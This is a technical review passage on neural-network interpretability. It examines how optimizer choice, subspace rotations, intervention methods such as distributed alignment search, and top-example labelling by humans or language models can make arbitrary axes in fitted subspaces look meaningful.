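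To isolate the effect of the basis, Singh ran a separate experiment on twelve problems of the same kind, restarting each from four randomly rotated versions of the same starting weights. Adam's fitted matrix changed by 33% on average, although every run matched the measurements. Reordering and sign-flipping the coordinates moved the starting weights just as far but changed the fitted matrix only by rounding error. Gradient descent gave the same matrix in every case. The rotations did not make Adam's recovery systematically better or worse, so no basis stood out as the right one.

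The dependence persisted on real data. When Singh filled in missing entries of four satellite and aerial images, Adam's fitted matrices differed by 5% to 18% from those of gradient descent at a very small learning rate. Gradient descent's matrices at two learning rates differed by at most 0.023%. When each method used its best learning rate, neither consistently predicted the missing entries better.

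### Attention twins

The same symmetry occurs inside transformers. An attention head multiplies each token's activation by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and the dot products between the results determine how much one token draws on another. These dot products depend on the two matrices only through W_QᵀW_K, so rotating both matrices by the same R leaves the head's behaviour unchanged.

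Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in each pair initially computed the same function, but one had randomly rotated query and key matrices in every head. Both were trained on the same data in the same order. As a control, Singh trained other pairs with a perturbation of about one part in ten million instead of a rotation, to see how far rounding errors alone could make two copies diverge.

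Under Adam, the outputs of the rotated twins differed by 0.4% after one step, about 10,000 times the difference between the control twins. By the end of training, the difference between their query-key products was 56% of the products' average size. This product is the same in every basis, so the difference isn't just a rotation of the heads' axes. Under SGD, the rotated twins stayed as close as the control twins. Under Muon, the rotated twins drifted far apart, but so did the control twins, which suggests numerical instability rather than a broken symmetry.

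Singh repeated the test on text with a six-layer transformer, and Adam again separated the twins at the first step. Their final validation losses were nearly the same (1.579 and 1.585), so a researcher could not have chosen between them on performance. The twins were still much more alike than networks from independent starts. Averaging weights after aligning the heads raised the loss by 0.052 for the twins and by 1.72 for the independent networks.

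Shared training before the split reduced the difference. On text, twins that split after 300 shared steps ended with query-key products 28% apart, compared with 54% for twins that split at the start. The experiments used models no wider than GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019, so the size of the effect in current large models is unknown. They also didn't test whether any of the resulting axes correspond to concepts.

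### Axes that come from training the network

An optimizer can pick axes when developers train the network, and later when an analyst trains a model on the network's activations. Axes picked during the network's training are present in the activations before any analysis begins.

The architecture gives no reason to expect meaningful axes in the residual stream. Jackson (2023) points out in *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* that rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding matrices gives a different network with the same outputs. SGD would keep the two networks' outputs identical throughout training, but Adam would not.

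Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, nevertheless found special coordinates in the residual stream. In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual-stream coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 that sometimes took extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. The kurtosis of the activations' entries was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

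To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues replaced layer normalization with a version that treats all directions alike, but the extreme values remained. Rotating the trained model's residual stream barely changed its loss, even with the rounding errors of real hardware, so the model's performance did not depend on those particular coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis in the stream was about 3. When every layer used the same rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for their weights, but they almost disappeared when each layer had its own rotation. The special axes seemed to arise from training many layers in one set of coordinates, and the researchers provisionally attributed them to Adam.

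Later experiments support them. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with SGD. The excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) rose past 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) changed Adam to compute its running averages in a rotated basis, and the extreme values effectively disappeared. *S2D* (2026) concludes from this line of work that the size of the extreme values is mostly a preventable by-product of the optimizer.

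This is good evidence that Adam creates the special coordinates, at least in small models, but weaker evidence about what they represent. Caples and Neuhaus mention early signs that learned features line up with these coordinates, but their main experiments measure only how extreme the values are.

The usual coordinates are better for Adam than random ones, but they aren't the best available. When Maes and colleagues randomly rotated all of a model's weights together before each Adam update, training slowed by 16% for GPT-2 and 96% for a vision transformer, though it hardly changed for an older kind of image network. But rotating each GPT-2 layer to match the main directions of its gradient made training faster than in the usual coordinates.

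Networks trained with optimizers other than Adam may have weaker special axes. Muon, for example, has no built-in preference for individual coordinates, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) names DeepSeek-V4 as one model that uses it. However, developers usually still train the token embeddings with Adam, and those embeddings write directly into the residual stream, so the special coordinates may not disappear.

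An analyst can find axes of this kind even after the activations have been rotated, by searching for directions with unusually extreme values. Activations are not unusually extreme along the randomly oriented rows of a probe trained by gradient descent, so this search does not find them.

The two kinds can still combine in one fit. If one coordinate's values are 20 times as large as another's, a weight one-twentieth the size has the same effect on the prediction but adds only one-twentieth as much to an L1 penalty. The penalty could then move a probe's axes towards coordinates that Adam made large, whether or not they have a special connection to the concept. Standardizing the activations first removes this advantage of scale.

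## Whether different fits agree, and whether interventions can decide between them

If the random start or the penalty determined the axes of an index model, refitting the model with a different start or penalty should give different axes. This check takes little compute, but its result depends on whether the analyst compares subspaces or individual axes, since two fits can span the same subspace without sharing any axes. Fits can also differ for reasons unrelated to rotation, such as directions that don't affect the network's output.

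### Measuring agreement

Let W₁ and W₂ hold, as rows, the orthonormal axes of two fits with k directions each. The matrix W₁W₂ᵀ contains the dot product of every axis in the first fit with every axis in the second. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ_k lie between 0 and 1, and the principal angles between the two subspaces are θᵢ = arccos σᵢ. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions orthogonal to those already chosen in their own subspace. Rotating either set of axes within its subspace leaves the singular values, and therefore the angles, unchanged.

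Xu and Yu scored their networks by the projection distance, the Frobenius norm of P₁ − P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the orthogonal projections onto the two subspaces. It equals √(2(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_k)), where θ₁, …, θ_k are the principal angles between the subspaces. For example, the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) makes angles of 0 and about 53 degrees with the plane of the first two coordinate axes, so the distance is √2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.13.

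Procrustes alignment rotates one basis to match the other, choosing R to minimise the size of RW₂ − W₁. If the singular value decomposition of W₁W₂ᵀ is UΣVᵀ, the best R is UVᵀ. The remaining squared difference is 2(1 − cos θ₁) + … + 2(1 − cos θ_k), which again depends only on the principal angles. A small remaining difference is therefore evidence that the subspaces agree, but not that the original axes did.

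To compare the axes, the analyst can pair each axis in one fit with an axis in the other and choose the pairing with the highest average absolute cosine. Suppose one fit to the product x₁x₂ returns the x₁ and x₂ axes and another returns the 45-degree axes u and v. Then W₁W₂ᵀ has rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both singular values are 1, so both principal angles and the projection distance are zero, and Procrustes alignment leaves no residual. But the average absolute cosine between paired axes is only 0.71, even for the best pairing.

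That is the lowest value possible in a plane. If the second basis is a random rotation of the first, the best pairing has an average cosine of 0.90, so a value that high can arise by chance. In four dimensions, the best pairing can fall to 0.5. A reported cosine between axes should therefore be compared with the values that random rotations of the shared subspace produce.

Agreement between subspaces needs a different baseline. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) measured an average principal angle of about 88.7 degrees between random low-dimensional subspaces of a residual stream with roughly 4,000 dimensions. Two subspaces at an average angle of 60 degrees would therefore be far from identical but much closer than chance. *Does LeWorldModel Preserve Local Action Geometry?* (2026) treats the angle between top eigenvectors as undefined when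 a matrix has the same eigenvalue in every direction.

### Several working directions for truth

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for directions that control whether a language model judges simple statements to be true. They trained between one and five orthonormal vectors together. They trained each vector to turn "No" into "Yes" when added to the activations for a false statement, and "Yes" into "No" when its component was removed from the activations for a true one. The training objective also penalised changes to the model's responses on unrelated tasks. All combinations of the vectors with non-negative weights form a cone, which for two vectors is a quarter of a plane.

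Yu and colleagues then tested 64 random directions from each cone. In Qwen2.5-7B, the interventions switched the answer every time for every cone size. In Gemma-2-9B, the rate never fell below 97.3%. The interventions were less reliable in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with two vectors to 27.1% with five. In Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 98.6% with one vector to 45.1% with two, but was 78.9% with four. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the failures come from how the vectors were trained rather than from the model.

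This variation lies inside one fitted subspace. An analyst who found any one of these directions in Qwen2.5-7B could have called it "the truth direction" and confirmed it by intervention. Yu and colleagues did not find meaningful labels for the cone's axes.

A cone restricts the choice of basis, because most rotations introduce directions with negative weights. A five-dimensional cone covers only 1/32 of its subspace. The cone's edges might be meaningful if directions just outside it did not work, but the random tests covered only directions inside it.

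Interventions can also work along several axes when the model uses only one feature. Suppose that later layers read truth from a single direction t, and that each of five orthonormal vectors has a cosine of about 0.45 with t. Adding any of them, or any non-negative mixture of them, raises the projection onto t. Removing an activation x's component along one of these vectors, v, is a stricter test, since it changes the projection by −(v·x)(v·t). If x lies along t, the projection falls by only about 20%, but the change can be much larger if x has a big component along v for reasons unrelated to truth.

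To further support the claim of extra structure, Yu and colleagues compared the vectors with the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with that direction, and the others had cosines below 10⁻⁸. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of 0.01 or 0.02. The much smaller values suggest that the fitting procedure forced the other vectors to be orthogonal to the difference direction, in which case their near-zero cosines are not evidence about the model.

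### Rotations between separately trained networks

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from a different random seed. The main tool is a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. McCann scores the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

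An autoencoder trained on the first copy mostly failed on the others, with average scores between −2.11 and 0.75 at different points in the network. McCann then used Procrustes alignment to find the rotation that best matched one copy's activations to another's on the same text. This rotation raised the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked uniformly random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with the 32.00 expected for random rotations in 512 dimensions, and their eigenvalues also matched the prediction for random rotations.

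McCann concludes that networks with the same architecture learn the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. As Jackson described, the surrounding weights can absorb this rotation. McCann's networks were initialized independently, unlike Singh's twins.

The rotation acts on all 512 dimensions, so it usually maps a plane in one network to a nearly perpendicular plane in another, rather than only changing the axes within one subspace. An analyst who fits two index models to the same network would never encounter this rotation, because both fits use the same activations. McCann's result is a reason to align networks before comparing their directions, but it does not determine which axes to use within a subspace.

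Reconstruction is also a lenient test of whether features match. In a much smaller transformer that McCann studied first, the autoencoders scored 0.976 to 0.990 after rotation, but they also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A stricter test is whether the same feature is active on the same tokens in two networks. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation was at most 0.075 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so many features still had no close counterpart.

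Another of McCann's measurements is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any alignment, at least 99% of the autoencoder directions in the middle layers had a counterpart in another copy with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best cosine with a given direction rarely exceeds 0.2. The autoencoders may all have started from the same random directions and moved little during training, in which case the matches would come from the analyst's initialization.

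### Directions that the output ignores

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) studies a third source of disagreement. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits (its scores for each possible next token) with respect to the activation. Adding a small steering vector v changes the logits by approximately Jv. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have the same effect on the logits, to this approximation.

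In an index model, n is any vector perpendicular to the index subspace. The effects of steering constrain only the projection Pv, so this variation lies outside the subspace and is unrelated to rotating a basis inside it. The proof has a gap because J differs from prompt to prompt, and a direction that has no effect on the output for one prompt may have an effect for another. Vectors that work identically on all prompts must differ by a vector that has no effect on the output for any of them.

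Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and sentiment. They measured effects in standard deviations of a classifier's score and treated differences below 0.2 as negligible. Their vector v was the difference in average activations between contrasting prompts. Adding a random perpendicular vector to v changed the score by an average of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also compared v with the direction of greatest variance in those activations. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores differed by at most about 0.25.

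These results show that the classifiers barely distinguished the vectors, but the difference between the vectors still changed the model's logits. For formality in Llama, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 119, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 64. For truthfulness in Qwen, the corresponding distances were 113 and 118.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that these extra shifts were only 47% to 73% as large as the shift from replacing v with a random vector of equal length. But a ratio of about 71% would appear even if the output responded equally to every direction, because v + n is one vector length from v, while an unrelated vector is √2 lengths away. All five ratios for Qwen were between 67% and 73%. The lower ratios for Llama are roughly what we would expect if v moved the logits more than a random vector does.

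The sentiment result for Llama is also hard to explain by directions that the output ignores. The two vectors had similar effects even though their cosine was −0.54. If the output ignored everything perpendicular to the first vector, the second should have pushed sentiment the opposite way. Perhaps neither vector moved the classifier's score much, or the perpendicular part of the second vector also had an effect.

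Finally, the estimate that most of the activation space is inert came from the variance of activations on 200 prompts. Such a sample can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and pushing activations along a direction in which they don't vary may still change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions without variance are the ones that don't affect the output. The mathematical argument still holds for directions that don't affect the output, but these experiments don't establish how many there are.

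### Distributed alignment search

A common reply to this kind of ambiguity is that the analyst should find directions by intervening on the network instead of predicting labels. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS):

1. Run the network on a base prompt and a source prompt, and record the activations h_b and h_s.
2. Replace h_b with h_b + P(h_s − h_b), where P = WᵀW. This is the swap that Tang and colleagues used, which copies the source's projection.
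3. Compare the new output with the output predicted by a hypothesis about what the subspace represents.
4. Adjust W by gradient descent to make the predictions succeed more often.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from addition, where the hypothesis is that the network stores whether to carry a one. The base prompt "17+25=" requires a carry and the source prompt "30+47=" does not, so a successful swap changes the answer from 42 to 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. For the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, DAS reached 65% at the best layer.

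Implementations usually rotate the whole activation, swap the first k coordinates and rotate back. If Q is the rotation and D is a diagonal matrix with k ones followed by zeros, the new activation is h_b + QᵀDQ(h_s − h_b). If W holds the first k rows of Q, then QᵀDQ = WᵀW = P.

As with the structural probe, replacing W with RW leaves P unchanged. The swapped activations, the network's output, the training loss and the accuracy therefore stay the same too. DAS cannot distinguish one basis of the subspace from another, however many prompts are used. According to Mueller and colleagues, the search starts from random orthogonal directions, so the rows it returns partly depend on those directions.

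A hypothesis with several variables assigns each variable its own subspace, and DAS can test whether that division is right. But it does not determine the basis within each subspace. For a 16-dimensional subspace, the size *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses for its random baseline when comparing DAS subspaces, this leaves 120 rotation angles undetermined.

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) intervened on whole subspaces, searching for the smallest one that preserved a model's answers to syllogisms when they removed all variation outside it. They found a plane in Qwen3-8B and a single direction in Gemma-4-12B. Averaged over the two models, removing this subspace lowered syllogism accuracy from 99% to 51%, where chance is 50%, but hardly affected performance on factual questions, working memory or arithmetic. Keeping only the subspace left syllogism accuracy at 99%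 but severely impaired the other tasks.

For Qwen, a numerical step produces the two basis vectors by keeping the direction of a working matrix's first column and making the second perpendicular to it. Swapping the columns would generally give different axes but exactly the same accuracies. Kean and Boix-Adsera plot activations in the plane without labelling its axes. The single direction in Gemma does not have this ambiguity.

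Perfect intervention scores may not even determine the subspace. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. For each of two candidate algorithms, they searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. After discarding redundant mappings, they found 159 with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm. Across networks of several sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one such mapping. The mappings differ in which neurons and which algorithm they use, not by a rotation of one basis. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer mappings, so tiny single-task networks may exaggerate the problem.

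Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic defence of DAS that an explanation needs only to predict and control behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of a subspace that passes the test, but it gives no reason to name the rows of W.

### Swapping one axis at a time

An analyst who wants evidence about axes could swap one coordinate instead of the whole projection. For the product x₁x₂, suppose the base is (1, 1) and the source is (2, 3). On axes u and v, rotated by 45 degrees, these points are (1.41, 0) and (3.54, −0.71).

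| Coordinate copied from the source | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | +1 |
| x₂ | 3 | +2 |
| u | 6.25 | +5.25 |
| v | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Both, in either basis | 6 | +5 |

All four axes have an effect, so having an effect does not single one out. But the two pairs differ in whether their separate changes add up to the joint change, which is 5 here. The changes for x₁ and x₂ add up to only 3 because the two coordinates interact. The changes for u and v add up to 5, and their sum equals the joint change for every base and source.

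A third basis also works for this one pair of points. One of its axes points from the base to the source, so swapping the coordinate along that axis produces the whole change, and swapping the perpendicular coordinate does nothing. A different source would break this pattern, so the analyst needs many pairs to test whether effects are additive.

As with principal Hessian directions, this advantage of u and v does not show how the network computes the response. Training on interventions would also select u or v. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and DAS searches for a single axis to swap so that the output matches the source's. The average squared error is 2 without a swap, 2 after swapping x₁ or x₂, and 1 after swapping u or v. Swapping along an axis at angle θ from the x₁ axis gives an error of 1 + cos² 2θ.

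The search would therefore settle on either u or v, which are equally good, depending on the random start. The analyst might then reject x₁ as no better than doing nothing, even though the response is x₁ times x₂.

### Swaps that create unnatural activations

A single-axis swap can also combine coordinate values that never occur together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. Copying u from the source (1, 1) into the base (1, −1) gives the point (2, 0), where x₁ is twice its natural maximum. Copying x₁ or x₂ instead keeps both within their natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping coordinates eventually produces unnatural points unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with those coordinates. The choice of basis therefore affects how much an intervention can be trusted.

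An intervention can produce the expected answer only because it creates unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues construct a small ReLU network that separates classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B input changes the answer to A, but only by switching on a hidden unit that stays at zero for every natural input of either class. The experiment would therefore seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses on natural inputs.

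Grant and colleagues also discuss a related problem with DAS that Makelov and colleagues reported in 2023. Suppose a two-dimensional representation has a first coordinate that tracks a concept but doesn't affect the output, and a second that affects the output but is always zero in practice. Replacing the base (0, 0)'s component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 with that of the source (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5), so the output changes and the diagonal appears to carry the concept. Swapping the whole plane gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged.

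An analyst can therefore catch this mistake by checking whether an axis still has an effect when the rest of its plane moves with it. The analyst can also penalise unnatural activations during the search. In a synthetic test, Grant and colleagues replaced the usual DAS objective with one that pulls swapped activations towards natural ones. The distance between the natural and swapped distributions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and interchange accuracy stayed above 99%.

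### Penalties and the directions that a network uses

Interventions are more decisive when two fits find different subspaces. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared three ways of finding directions in the same activations: ordinary least squares, which minimises prediction error; ridge regression, which adds an L2 penalty of strength λ; and DAS, which they trained only on the results of interventions.

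They used a small transformer and Llama-2-7B. The transformer was trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. Predicting the next symbol requires the probability of each state, and because the three probabilities sum to one, they vary in a plane. From Llama, the researchers predicted the birth years of 8,000 named people born in the twentieth century. They looked for a single direction, swapped two people's projections onto it, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the source person's.

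| Network | Method | Prediction error | Intervention error | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 0° |

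Least squares predicted best in both networks, but swapping along its direction in Llama gave the same error as no intervention. Swapping along the ridge direction roughly halved that error and came close to DAS.

The explanation lies in how regression treats directions with little variance. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

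where n is the number of examples. Suppose the target has a variance of 1 and an irrelevant component has a standard deviation of 0.01. With 8,000 examples, chance alone gives it a covariance of about 0.0001, so least squares assigns it a weight of about 1.1. A relevant component with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 gets only 0.25. With λ = 10,000, the value that worked best in Llama, the weights become 0.00009 and 0.19.

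The disagreement between least squares and ridge therefore comes from weak correlations in the activations, not from rotating a basis. In the small transformer these correlations were not sampling noise, because the data included every possible sequence up to length eight. One component with almost no variance still held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Testing on held-out data exposed the problem in Llama, where the error of least squares rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but not in the small transformer, where least squares still predicted about ten times better than ridge.

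Emneby and colleagues chose λ by intervention error, which gave ridge some advantage when it was later evaluated on the same measure. But they chose among only about a dozen fits, each trained purely on prediction, so the choice could hardly have produced a 26-degree match by chance in 4,096 dimensions. Ridge also did not simply pick out the largest activations. The variance along its direction in Llama was 3.83, compared with 25,570 along the top principal component. The evidence is limited to one large model, and even the best directions left about half of the original intervention error.

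In Llama, the comparison involves a single axis, because the model for birth year has only one index. In the small transformer it involves a plane, and Emneby and colleagues report the larger principal angle because DAS gives no preferred basis there. The ridge probe returns one weight vector for each hidden state, but the labels on these vectors come from the targets. If the researchers had fitted the probe to rotated combinations of the three probabilities, they would have got different weight vectors but the same plane and the same intervention results.

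## How arbitrary axes acquire convincing labels

After fitting an index model, a researcher usually wants to name its axes. The standard procedure is to project many examples onto an axis, read those with the highest scores, and describe what they have in common. The researcher may then check whether the description predicts the scores of other examples. An axis whose orientation was set by random initialization can still yield a clear description that predicts these scores well, because the procedure never compares the axis with others in the same subspace.

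### From top examples to a scored label

Researchers now often leave the naming and checking to a language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a typical version, which they applied to the features of sparse autoencoders:

1. Collect up to 15 texts on which the feature is most active.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini write a short description of what these texts share.
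3. Assemble 100 test texts, of which 50 activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 don't activate it at all.
4. Have a second copy of GPT-4o-mini predict, from the description, which of the test texts activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5. To label an axis of an index model this way, the analyst could count a text as active if its projection onto the axis exceeded some threshold.

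Every axis ranks the texts, so the first step always produces a list, and the second step describes whatever the list contains. The last step can reject a bad description, since one that misses the pattern scores near 0.5. But a high score shows only that the description fits this axis. An axis 20 degrees away might have scored just as well with the same description or a slightly different one.

### How many axes are close enough to a concept

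Suppose again that x₁ measures how formal a text is and x₂ how positive, and that the fitted plane is the x₁–x₂ plane. Suppose also that the scores are isotropic, meaning that x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The scores on two axes at an angle θ then have correlation cos θ.

An axis 30 degrees from formality has a correlation of 0.87 with it. Axes within 30 degrees of formality span 60 of the plane's 180 degrees, so a third of all axes correlate with formality at 0.87 or more, ignoring sign. Another third correlate that strongly with positivity. Every orthonormal basis of the plane has an axis within 45 degrees of formality, which gives a correlation of at least 0.71. In two-thirds of bases, one axis correlates with formality and the other with positivity, both at 0.87 or more. An analyst who picked a basis at random would therefore usually get two axes with good labels.

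Reading only the top examples makes a tilted axis look even more like a pure one. If scores are normally distributed and an axis is tilted 30 degrees from formality towards positivity, texts that score three standard deviations above average on it are, on average, 2.6 standard deviations above average in formality and 1.5 in positivity. Nearly all of these texts would be strikingly formal, and a reader could easily treat their positive tone as incidental.

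An imprecise label can also do well in the scoring step. Under the same assumptions, a text falls on the same side of the average for two axes θ degrees apart with probability 1 − θ/180. Someone who knew exactly how formal each text was could therefore predict whether a text scored above average with 83% accuracy on an axis tilted 30 degrees from formality, and with 75% accuracy at 45 degrees. An analyst might blame the errors on an imperfect judge rather than on the angle.

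These figures are for an analyst who had formality in mind from the start. Usually the analyst looks at the examples first and then chooses a name, and the diagonals of this plane also have plausible names (congratulatory speeches and official warnings). With four names 45 degrees apart, every axis in the plane correlates with one of them at 0.92 or more.

When one concept varies more than the other, even more axes correlate strongly with it. If formality has twice the standard deviation of positivity, 55% of axes have a correlation of 0.87 or more with formality, because formality contributes more of the variance along most axes.

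An axis is less likely to match a concept closely by chance in a larger subspace, provided the analyst chose the concept in advance. With isotropic scores, 13% of axes in three dimensions correlate with a given concept at 0.87 or more, compared with only about 0.06% in ten dimensions. A basis of a ten-dimensional subspace is guaranteed only to have at least one axis with a correlation of 0.32 or more. But a larger subspace may also contain more concepts that someone could name, and an analyst who chooses among them after seeing the axes loses much of this protection against chance matches.

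### Human readers and random directions

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of direction matters to human readers. They took 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They represented each sentence by BERT's final-layer activation at the special token that opens it.

Annotators then read sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top-scoring sentences for a single neuron, some contained the top-scoring sentences for a random direction, and some contained sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-scoring or random. Two people judged each set.

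| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions did as well as neurons, and at least one annotator found a pattern in every random-direction set. The low figure for random sentences shows that the annotators were mostly responding to something real in the other sets. But the samples are small enough that a difference of 15 percentage points between neurons and random directions could easily have gone undetected.

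The patterns often did not carry over between collections. On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were statements about dated events, such as a band signing a new contract. In the novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

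Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction often come from one cluster and share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space, so a different cluster is furthest out in each. The label then applies to that cluster, and the concept it names need not become more common along the whole axis. A few unusual sentences recurred, including a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was among the top ten for 56 neurons. But the effect persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

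Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 1.9% of the examined pairs of neurons and common words, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the neuron in all four collections, a far higher rate than chance would produce. This check covered only neurons, so we don't know whether random directions would have done as well.

The experiment is good evidence that a clear pattern in the top examples does not validate an axis. It is less direct evidence about index models, because the random directions came from all 768 dimensions of BERT's activations rather than from a subspace fitted to predict something.

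### Automated scores for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on untrained versions of the same models with random weights. They used Llama-3.1-70B to write a description of each feature. To score the descriptions, they highlighted either the words that activated the feature or other words in each text, and had the language model judge from the description whether the highlighting was correct.

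In the largest model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers fed the trained network a fresh random vector in place of every word, so that the same word never had the same representation twice, and the scores fell close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

Random, untrained networks mostly produced features tied to one or a few words. In one such network, a feature responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Its description began with "nouns denoting people who train others", which sounds more abstract than what the feature did. In trained networks, features became less tied to particular words in later layers, and some of these broader features still had high scores.

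Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average scores miss this difference, not that the features of trained networks are meaningless. For index models, this means that a good score can come from regularities in the text, without any learned computation. But this control replaces the network, while rotating an index model's axes leaves the network unchanged, so the control doesn't test whether two bases of the same fitted subspace would score equally well.

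### Automated scores for random features

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and restricted the features. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstructed activation. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers kept every decoder vector within 37 degrees of its random starting direction throughout training (a cosine of at least 0.8). The labels of these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. One label from the restricted autoencoders was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

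A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so 0.6 is a large movement towards the feature. The encoder vectors were also free to learn, and they determine which texts activate each feature and therefore what its label should be. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that random directions earn labels as good as learned ones.

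In another control, which is closer to labeling an arbitrary axis, Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder vectors at random values and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder. Each feature's activity therefore depended on a projection onto a random direction. About 30% of these features scored above 0.7, so random projections can get fairly good labels, but much less reliably than learned features.

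We should expect a higher success rate inside a fitted plane. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given concept direction, whereas a third of the axes in a plane lie within 30 degrees of any concept direction in it. None of these three studies tested rotations within a fitted subspace, so this is a prediction from the geometry.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders find the correct directions. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly those of the common features. The fourth recovered 43%. A fairly good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the labeled directions are correct.

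### Networks in which rotation destroys the labels

In some networks, the neurons' own axes are clearly easier to label than rotated ones. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, showed this for the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet image network trained on photographs of places. Earlier research had found individual units no easier to label than random combinations of them.

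"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) marked the image regions where each unit's activation was in the top 0.5% for that unit. It compared these with regions that people had labeled with concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. The overlap score was the area in both regions divided by the area in either. A unit that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector for its best-matching concept.

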